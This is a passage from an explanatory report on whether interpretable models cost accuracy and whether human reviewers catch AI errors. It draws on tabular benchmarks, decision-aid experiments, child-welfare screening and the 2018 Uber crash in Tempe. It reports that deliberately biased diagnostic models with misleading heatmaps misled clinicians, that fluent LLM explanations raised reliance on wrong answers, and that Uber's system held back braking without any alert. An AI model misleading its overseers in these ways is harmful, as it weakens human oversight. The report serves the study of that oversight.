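Noise in the data is one plausible reason for the pattern. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illness, divorce and other events that no application form records, so a complex model can't predict repayment much better than a simple one. The wing data come from controlled experiments in which several inputs jointly determine the sound, so a model limited to the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs may miss part of the relationship. The coupon table doesn't fit this explanation very well, since drivers' choices are presumably noisy too.

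Line failures are probably more like loan defaults than wing noise, because lightning and unrecorded damage make them hard to predict. Conductor temperature is more like wing noise, but engineers already have readable physical formulas for it.

### Tuning and newer rivals

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own model, reprints a recent version of the whole leaderboard. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means that one model should beat another on ten tables for every one it loses. With default settings, the EBM is rated 1,192 and LightGBM 1,184. Tuning and combining several versions of each model adds 63 points to the EBM's rating and 227 to LightGBM's, so too little tuning doesn't explain the EBM's position. A study that skips tuning and combining could therefore find no trade-off simply because it handicapped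 the opaque model.

The gap is much larger for predicting quantities than for predicting categories. The ratings imply that a tuned CatBoost would beat a tuned EBM on about 64 per cent of the tables where the task is to predict a category, and on about 89 per cent where it is to predict a quantity. The 89 per cent figure is rough because TabArena has only 13 tables for predicting quantities.

An Elo rating measures how often a model wins but not by how much. To show the margin, the leaderboard also gives each model's "improvability". *Distance from the Best*, evaluma's guide to ranking software, defines this as the average percentage by which a model would have to reduce its error to match the best model on each table.

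| Model | Categories (38 tables) | Quantities (13 tables) |
|---|---|---|
| EBM, tuned | 22.1 per cent | 16.4 per cent |
| CatBoost, tuned | 19.0 per cent | 10.2 per cent |
| LimiX-2 | 4.1 per cent | 1.0 per cent |

LimiX-2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that developers train in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input, much as a language model takes a prompt, and predicts the missing labels without further training. Models of this kind now hold all the top ten places. The studies that found little or no trade-off mostly compared additive models with older alternatives, so they don't show whether an EBM is as accurate as the best opaque models of 2026. On TabArena, an EBM is usually less accurate than those models.

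These percentages can make a small difference look large. On a dataset about airline customers, the EBM's AUC was 0.986 and the best single models reached 0.995. If error means the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, the EBM would have to reduce its error by 64 per cent to close this gap of 0.009. On the home loan dataset, a reduction of only 1 per cent would be enough to match the best single models.

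A foundation model isn't always more accurate, either. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for the EBM, 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of up to 0.005 would be unimportant. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes.

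### Simpler models and hybrids

The EBM is one of the most accurate readable models, so its results are a poor guide to the accuracy of a table of points or a short tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 data sets. The EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were clearly the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, the EBM had only a slight advantage, and the results of most other methods overlapped. A utility that wants to know whether a line will fail may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a small tree over an EBM, but it would have to check this on its own records. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

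A possible compromise is to fit a simple rule to a foundation model's predictions. The system in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) first fits one weighted sum for the whole table. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model to find similar past cases and fits a second weighted sum that corrects the first. The prediction combines only these two sums, so the contribution shown for each input is exact. But the rule changes from case to case, and an opaque network chooses the similar cases. An operator could check tonight's calculation but would not have a general rule for when the line will fail.

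### Images, language and control

One inspectable model for images is the concept bottleneck, a network that first estimates named features, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2020 that their best version identified about 80 per cent of birds correctly, compared with about 82 per cent for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A person could also correct a wrongly estimated feature, which improved the predictions.

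In 2019, Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the bird-identifying network that Rudin describes. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design, but this doesn't show how such models would compare with today's best image models. A model that predicts from named concepts can also be accurate but harder to interpret than it looks. Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that the score for a concept may contain information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Such a model may match an opaque one partly because it uses this extra information.

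The loss of accuracy is harder to measure in language models. Steerling-8B's shortfall may be partly due to less training, and sparse language models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability. A utility that needs a general assistant to read maintenance reports therefore can't yet choose a fully inspectable model that is about as capable as an ordinary one.

Readable rules can work well for control when the task is small and the inputs are meaningful. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that played the video game Pong, and the tree played as well as the network. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, so it didn't have to interpret the screen. A tool that plans ten switching steps on a national grid faces a much harder problem, and a tree that imitated it closely might be too large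 for anyone to read.

### What accuracy scores leave out

Benchmarks test models before experts have corrected them, which can put readable models at a disadvantage. For example, the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was real, so deleting it would probably have lowered the model's test score while making the model safer to use for admissions. Erickson and colleagues also note that they did not create new inputs from the existing ones, and that doing so might change the ranking. Readable models can help people create such inputs, as Rudin found with New York's grid records.

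Scores can also overstate how well readable models perform, because they don't account for a model's size. An EBM with 4,000 terms is scored the same way as one with 20, although nobody will read the larger one in full. TabArena's results also come from averages of several fitted models, which are harder to study than a single one.

Another problem is target leakage, which occurs when an input reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. A utility's records might include a repair code that staff enter only after a line has failed. Any model could use the code to get excellent test results, then fail in the control room, where predictions are made before the code is entered. An engineer who reads an inspectable model may notice that it uses the code, but checking when each input becomes available would also reveal the problem in an opaque model.

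Conditions can also change after the test. Erickson and colleagues restricted TabArena to data where a random split between training and test cases is appropriate, and left data that changes over time for later work. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 data sets, includes tests on later periods and on new groups. Going by the ratings that Cheng and colleagues reprint, the foundation model Kumo-Tabular would beat a tuned CatBoost on about 95 per cent of TabArena's tables with categories, but only about 80 per cent of BeyondArena's. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so changing conditions may not explain the smaller lead. BeyondArena's classification leaderboard has no EBM, so it doesn't show whether readable models hold up better or worse in these tests.

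### When a one-point loss is worth accepting

Suppose the utility makes 10,000 predictions a year about whether a line will be in danger the next day. An opaque model is right 95 per cent of the time and a scoring table 94 per cent, so the model makes 500 errors and the table makes 600. If all errors are equally harmful and nobody checks the predictions, the table leads to 100 more errors.

If operators catch 10 per cent of the opaque model's errors by looking at other instruments, 450 remain. With the table, they would have to catch 150 of the 600 errors, or 25 per cent, to do equally well. If reading the table also led them to overturn 30 correct predictions, they would have to catch 180 errors, or 30 per cent. Spending one extra minute on each prediction would take 167 hours a year, so the table would have to reduce errors further to justify that time.

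The table has a better chance if an engineer can fix a fault once for everyone. For example, both models may have learned that recently repaired lines are safe, because the utility used to inspect those lines every week. When the inspections stop, relying on this pattern causes 200 extra errors a year in each model, bringing the opaque model to 700 and the table to 800. If the engineer had noticed the pattern in the table and removed it, the table would make about 600 errors and be the better choice. The table loses this advantage if an audit of the opaque model would have found the same fault.

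### Testing the models after correction

The utility could settle much of the dispute for its own grid by giving two teams the same records and the same number of hours. One team would build and correct a readable model, and the other would build an opaque model and audit it with explanation tools. Both teams would then predict failures in a later period that included a heatwave, and the utility would compare their errors. It could also borrow a test from Billa and colleagues, who withheld a quarter of the range of outcomes from training to see how well models predicted values absent from the training data.

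For yes-or-no predictions from noisy tables, existing results make it reasonable to start with a readable model and require evidence before replacing it. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with linear models or decision trees, then moving on to additive models and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. For predictions of precise physical quantities, the utility should expect a larger loss of accuracy from a readable model and include a foundation model in the comparison from the start. For photographs and general language tasks, it will probably need an opaque component, but it can test whether a readable rule built on that component's output is accurate enough.

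## Do people decide better when they can see the model's reasons?

A readable model can help an engineer who has an afternoon to study it. The operator has a harder task, which is to decide whether a particular warning is right when the line may trip in ten minutes. A scoring table that is slightly less accurate than a neural network belongs on the control-room screen only if it helps the operator catch more errors.

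Experiments on this question measure three outcomes: understanding (how well a person can predict the model's output), the accuracy of the decisions the person makes with the model's help, and how often the person catches the model's errors. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. An operator may have memorised the scoring table and still accept a warning that depends on a broken wind sensor. An operator who accepts every output of a model that is right 95 per cent of the time will also be right 95 per cent of the time, but will catch none of its errors.

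### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated the prices of Manhattan apartments with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and people saw either its formula or just its output. The two-fact formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

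Understanding improved as expected. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who saw the long one were worst. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through models that researchers usually consider readable, and similarly found that people became less accurate as the number of operations rose.

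Seeing the short formula hardly changed the decisions people made with the model. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. People who saw the formula didn't follow the model more closely, although in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in it.

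Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting a large error. In the test, the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the output. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result.

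In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the formula again did worse when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. The researchers suspect information overload, in which the numbers in the formula distract people from the odd apartment. Another possibility is that a sensible-looking formula persuades people to trust the result. But the warning should not have removed that effect, so the fourth experiment fits the distraction explanation better.

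These results put two of the four principles in conflict. Inspectable models are meant to let the operator read the rule, but selective aggregation keeps off the screen whatever the operator doesn't need at that moment, which is why designers who use it suppress alarms when too many arrive at once. A scoring table on the main display competes with the camera image of the grass fire for the operator's attention.

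A model can be inspectable without always showing its formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until the user asks for it and training a separate model to flag unusual cases. The user would then open the formula when a flag appears. This depends on the separate model flagging the right cases, because a user who sees no flag has little reason to look.

The study also contains a good argument for readable models. The researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading their own formula and noticing that it valued extra bathrooms too highly, which they say would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a fault when they read the model, whereas people busy estimating one price after another were more likely to miss it.

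### Explanations that increase agreement

Many earlier experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. With the AI's help, people reached 75 per cent. An explanation could raise that figure just by making people agree with the AI more often, but they would have done better still if they had left the task to the AI.

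To remove this effect, Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

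On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they reached 88 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. Having a person instead of a program choose the highlighted passages didn't help people judge the beer reviews, so poor explanations weren't the only problem.

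Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that could not be seen in the averages. With book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on books and may have learned from them to rely on it less.

Explanations could harm the utility even if average accuracy stays the same or improves. Suppose the switching tool makes 990 sound proposals and 10 bad ones, and adding explanations leads the operator to accept ten more of the sound proposals and two more of the bad ones. The operator now makes eight more correct decisions, but the explanations have made things worse if carrying out a bad proposal is more than five times as harmful as refusing a sound one.

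Some studies can't show whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept any advice would have looked like a success.

### Clinicians and biased models

Medical training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe an experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants decided whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models in the experiment were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the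 clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had supposedly used.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without a heatmap | Change with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are in percentage points, from a baseline of 73 per cent without AI. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the researchers made the bias in the heatmaps obvious by highlighting only areas unrelated to the illness. They expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the advice, but clinicians kept diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

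A heatmap is a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model, so this result is stronger evidence against relying on such explanations than against readable models. Clinicians might have rejected the rule "pneumonia is likely at age 80 or over" if they had seen it, whereas they would first have to interpret a highlighted patch of bone, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this. Their study was also an online survey, so participants couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague to look at the X-ray.

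Other medical studies have found small or uncertain benefits from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when the prediction came with a heatmap. The additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation and found that counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But its 118 participants weren't medical experts, and users may accept a wrong answer even when they are satisfied with the explanation.

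### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

The largest collection of evidence covers AI assistance in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

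People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

It mattered much more which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same set-up for different tasks, and the pattern is visible in two of them:

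| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent | 73 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Identifying birds | 81 per cent | 73 per cent | 90 per cent |

This may be because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no good basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If so, explanations would help only readers who already know enough to judge them, and a grid operator usually knows far more about overloads than an online volunteer knows about fake reviews.

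The average does not apply to every combination of people and AI, because the experiments differed greatly and the factors the researchers examined explain only part of the variation. About 85 per cent of the results came from choices among fixed options, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their results suggested a benefit, but chance could explain it. The comparison also assumes that somebody knows whether people or the AI are better at the task. A utility may know this for ordinary evenings but not for the first week of extreme heat.

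The finding about explanations comes mostly from comparing experiments that used explanations with different experiments that didn't, and these may have varied in other ways. It fits well with the randomised comparisons by Bansal and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that every explanation is useless.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. Steyvers and colleagues (2025, *What large language models know and what people think they know*) found that longer explanations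 made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate.

Being able to question the model doesn't guarantee a good joint decision either. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave descriptions of medical problems to 1,298 members of the British public. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a group that used whatever other sources they liked.

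A newer meta-analysis, *The effect of explainable AI-based decision support on human task performance* (Haag, 2025), also supports what Vaccaro and colleagues found about explanations. People classified cases better with explained AI than without AI, but the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. The apparent effect of explanations depended on a study's risk of bias.

These studies leave the earlier conclusions mostly unchanged, but suggest that sources may help more than arguments. Developers have since replaced the language models used in the studies with ones that make fewer mistakes, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found continues, people will more often make the result worse as models overtake them at a task, unless designers change what people do.

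### Deciding first

Designers can delay the AI's advice until the person has thought about the problem. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called such designs "cognitive forcing" in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in photographed meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Depending on the design, people had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with simply showing its advice and an explanation.

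People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so a utility couldn't assume that every operator would gain equally.

The third apartment experiment also supports this, since people who had estimated a price beforehand were no worse at correcting the model when they saw its formula. On the grid, the tool could ask the operator to name a preferred remedy before showing its own. This would take perhaps a minute, which is acceptable when planning tomorrow's switching but might be too long when a line is about to trip. The utility could reserve this step for serious decisions that aren't urgent. It would also have to watch for operators who enter the first remedy that comes to mind just to see the tool's answer.

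### Making errors cheap to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) treats over-reliance as partly a sensible response to effort, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Suppose an operator thinks a proposal has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong one would do 100 units of harm. Checking is then worth at most 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. The operator will skip the check if it means tracing the model's reasoning and takes 5 units of effort on the same scale, but has a reason to check if a quick look at a diagram takes only 0.5.

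The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to see. They made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could check the answer just as quickly themselves, or when the explanation was as hard to follow as the maze. Larger payments for correct answers also affected how much people over-relied on the AI.

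This helps explain why the results conflict. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge the review, whereas someone looking at a route drawn on a maze can check it against the walls. People can check a switching proposal in a similar way with a power-flow calculation, drawn as a diagram with any overloaded line in red. But if the calculation uses the same faulty weather feed as the tool, the diagram will make a bad plan look safe.

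Operators can't quickly check some predictions, such as that a cable joint will fail. In these cases, the best an explanation can do may be to direct the operator to separate evidence, such as the joint's temperature history or the latest inspection photograph.

### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision aids recommend an answer and then defend it, which leaves the person to accept or reject it. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against several options and lets the person weigh them. For the overloaded line, it might look like this:

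| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute power through another substation | Cuts the load to 82 per cent of the rating and needs no change in generation | Leaves the hospital on a single cable |
| Reduce a power station's output | Keeps both hospital cables in use | Expensive, and takes eight minutes |
| Wait ten minutes | Demand usually falls at this hour | The line keeps heating, and a fire is burning below it |

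An operator who sees only the first row, presented as a recommendation with supporting evidence, may not think about the hospital. The table shows the objection while the operator is deciding. It may also help an operator who already has a plan, because they can use the tool to test that plan instead of being given arguments for the tool's own.

Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024 with a task about house prices. People decided more accurately when given evidence for and against each possibility than when given a recommendation, and they relied less on wrong advice. But they were also slightly more likely to ignore good advice, which would matter on a grid where the tool is usually right.

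GridOptions, the tool that offers operators a set of plans to prevent overloads, applies the idea in a real control room at TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of Germany's. Its search method, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call quality-diversity optimisation, looks for good plans that differ from one another, so that the operator doesn't receive several versions of the same plan.

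Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that this approach uses operators' expertise and mitigates both over-reliance and under-reliance. That is a reasonable expectation, but they base it on the design and not on measurements of operators' decisions. One of them also works at TenneT, which uses the approach. Its use there shows that it is practical, but it is still unknown whether it helps operators choose better plans or notice more bad ones. A longer list takes more time to read, and a busy operator might habitually choose the top plan.

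Simulations suggest that operators would have useful alternatives to compare. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, built a tool with a setting for the balance between switching lines and redispatching, which means changing the output of power stations. On days with overloads, a middle setting needed about 57 per cent as many switching operations as a switching-only plan and 20 per cent as much redispatching as a redispatching-only plan. It also removed more of the overload than either.

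The same simulations show why the column of evidence against a plan matters. The researchers took switching plans made for one forecast and tested them with different amounts of wind. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced overloads, but a few made them much worse than doing nothing. A display that includes this test would show the operator which plans depend on an accurate forecast. The operator couldn't tell this from the expected result alone.

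### From online volunteers to trained operators

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and involved people who had never used the model before. A grid operator may use the same failure model for years, and would have time to learn a scoring table until it was no longer distracting. Experience also helps people recognise odd cases. An operator would probably notice an impossible line rating sooner than a volunteer would notice a strange number of bathrooms.

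Other differences make the operator's task harder. In the beer experiment, the AI was wrong on 8 of 50 reviews, and people learned after each one whether they had been right. A switching tool may be wrong once in 100 proposals, and the operator may never find out what would have happened under another plan. After months of sound advice, an operator may check less carefully than a volunteer who sees an error every few minutes. So although the laboratory results could underestimate how well operators catch errors, they could also overestimate it.

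Experiments with professionals only partly close the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference in their analysis, and the clinicians who saw biased models had years of relevant training. But professionals in studies often work under artificial conditions too. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* notes that some participants rushed through its questionnaire, although understanding a model takes time, and that written cases leave out signs of illness that a clinician would see at the bedside.

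Short experiments are good for showing that a popular assumption can fail. They have shown that people may understand a model better and still correct it less, and the third and fourth apartment experiments help explain why. A utility can't use them to predict how large the effect will be among its own staff. They also don't measure what engineers gain from examining a model before anyone uses it, as the researchers did when they found the bathroom fault.

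A utility could test its displays on its own operators in a simulator, including some cases with bad advice and some with bad explanations. It could make the bad explanations using the method in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), where researchers shuffled the reasons attached to an AI's recommended insulin doses and showed them to clinicians without disclosing the change. If operators are just as willing to follow a proposal when its reasons are shuffled, they probably aren't using the reasons to judge it.

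Such tests need more cases than most control rooms can easily supply. Suppose operators catch 50 per cent of bad proposals with the present display, and the utility wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 60 per cent. At the usual significance level, it needs nearly 400 bad proposals with each display. Twenty operators would each have to judge about 40 bad proposals, or 400 proposals in all if only one in ten is bad. Making errors more frequent would shorten the test, but it would also make the operators more watchful.

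## Do people in the loop catch the machine's errors in practice?

Few control rooms can run a test that large, but other organisations have used human reviewers for years, and some have recorded how well the reviewers did. These records are easy to misread because a reviewer can make a system safer while adding to its mistakes.

Suppose the switching tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The operator catches 12 of the 20 but also rejects 29 of the 980 sound ones. This raises the number of errors from 20 to 37, counting the eight wrong recommendations still carried out and the 29 sound ones rejected. But if carrying out a wrong recommendation does ten units of harm and rejecting a sound one does one, total harm falls from 200 units to 80 + 29 = 109.

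### Where a reviewer is worth having

Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches, f the share of sound ones the reviewer rejects, and r the harm of a missed error divided by the harm of a needless rejection. Review reduces harm if

d × p × r > f × (1 − p)

In the example, d is 60 per cent, f is about 3 per cent and r is 10. If these stay the same while the tool gets better or worse, the results are:

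| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Harm without review | Harm with review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 427 |
| 20 | 200 | 109 |
| 2 | 20 | 38 |

The same operator, working just as carefully, does more harm than good when fewer than about five recommendations in 1,000 are wrong. The real threshold may be higher, because d tends to fall as errors become rarer. But if a missed error could black out a city, r might be 1,000 instead of 10, and review would be worthwhile even for a very reliable tool.

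A reviewer also doesn't have to see every recommendation. Suppose the software can pick out 200 doubtful ones that contain 15 of the 20 errors. An operator who reviews only those, with the same rates of catching and rejecting, reduces the harm to about 116 units, which is nearly as good as reviewing all 1,000, for a fifth of the work. If the lighter load helps the operator catch 12 of the 15 errors instead of nine, harm falls to about 86. These results depend on the software identifying the doubtful recommendations, and on d and f, which a utility can learn only by measuring them.

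### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to see how reviewers respond to bad advice from a model. When someone phones the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model computes from county records to predict outcomes such as the child's removal from home. For the highest-risk cases, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

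For some time the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often because database queries wrongly returned zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each worker had seen with the score the model would have given with correct inputs. Workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the one on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15 per cent of the rest, so the workers seem to have had good reasons for their decisions.

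Workers did less well when scores were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the software flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57 per cent of those it had flagged wrongly. Overestimates below the top range of scores made little visible difference to what workers did.

These results don't show that anyone noticed the fault. The workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could reach a sensible decision without realising the score was wrong. This hardly matters for preventing harm, but it means that the protection came from information that didn't pass through the faulty calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and they leave open whether people who start work with a score in front of them would do as well. The study was retrospective,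 many of the faulty scores were only slightly off, and even a correctly calculated score is a prediction that may be wrong about the child.

The later paper *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the team's earlier study using corrected data from the county. In cases where workers had a choice, if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated as high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9 per cent of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children. Workers who used the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 percentage points instead of 17.9. Part of the difference arises because the workers investigated fewer children overall, but the ratio of the Black investigation rate to the white rate also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16.

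A smaller gap doesn't show whether the right children got a visit, and the data weren't enough to determine this. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers with the tool, but in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. They added that the measure suits the tool more than the workers, who were not trying to predict the same outcomes.

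*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence about children's safety, from a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county (N = 4,681). Teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could see a risk score, which they were free to ignore. Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups.

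The workers did not achieve this by following the score, since they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left them more time to consider what had recently changed at home. The trial compared workers with and without the tool. It couldn't test the algorithm deciding alone, which the law and practical constraints ruled out, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how that would have gone. They think it would probably have gone worse.

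### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. She was on the loop and not in it. The account by the US accident investigators, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), makes it possible to follow the last six seconds:

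| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
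| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. The designers hadn't provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was supposed to give the operator time to take over, but no sound or light signalled that it had begun. When the alert came, the car was less than four metres from the woman.

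Earlier in the same trip, the car had warned the operator that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, a normal reaction time for someone who isn't expecting trouble. With that reaction time, even an alert 1.2 seconds before the impact would have been too late. The software's classification of the object had started changing four seconds earlier, but alerts at every change might have been so frequent that operators stopped listening.

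The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The investigators gave her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator's face, but the company made poor use of such tools to check on its staff.

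The Volvo's own, simpler emergency braking system might have saved the woman, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. With Volvo's system off, Uber relied on a person, who couldn't react in a fraction of a second as the automatic brakes could.

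Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. This largely fits Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had limited control over.

### What happens to skill

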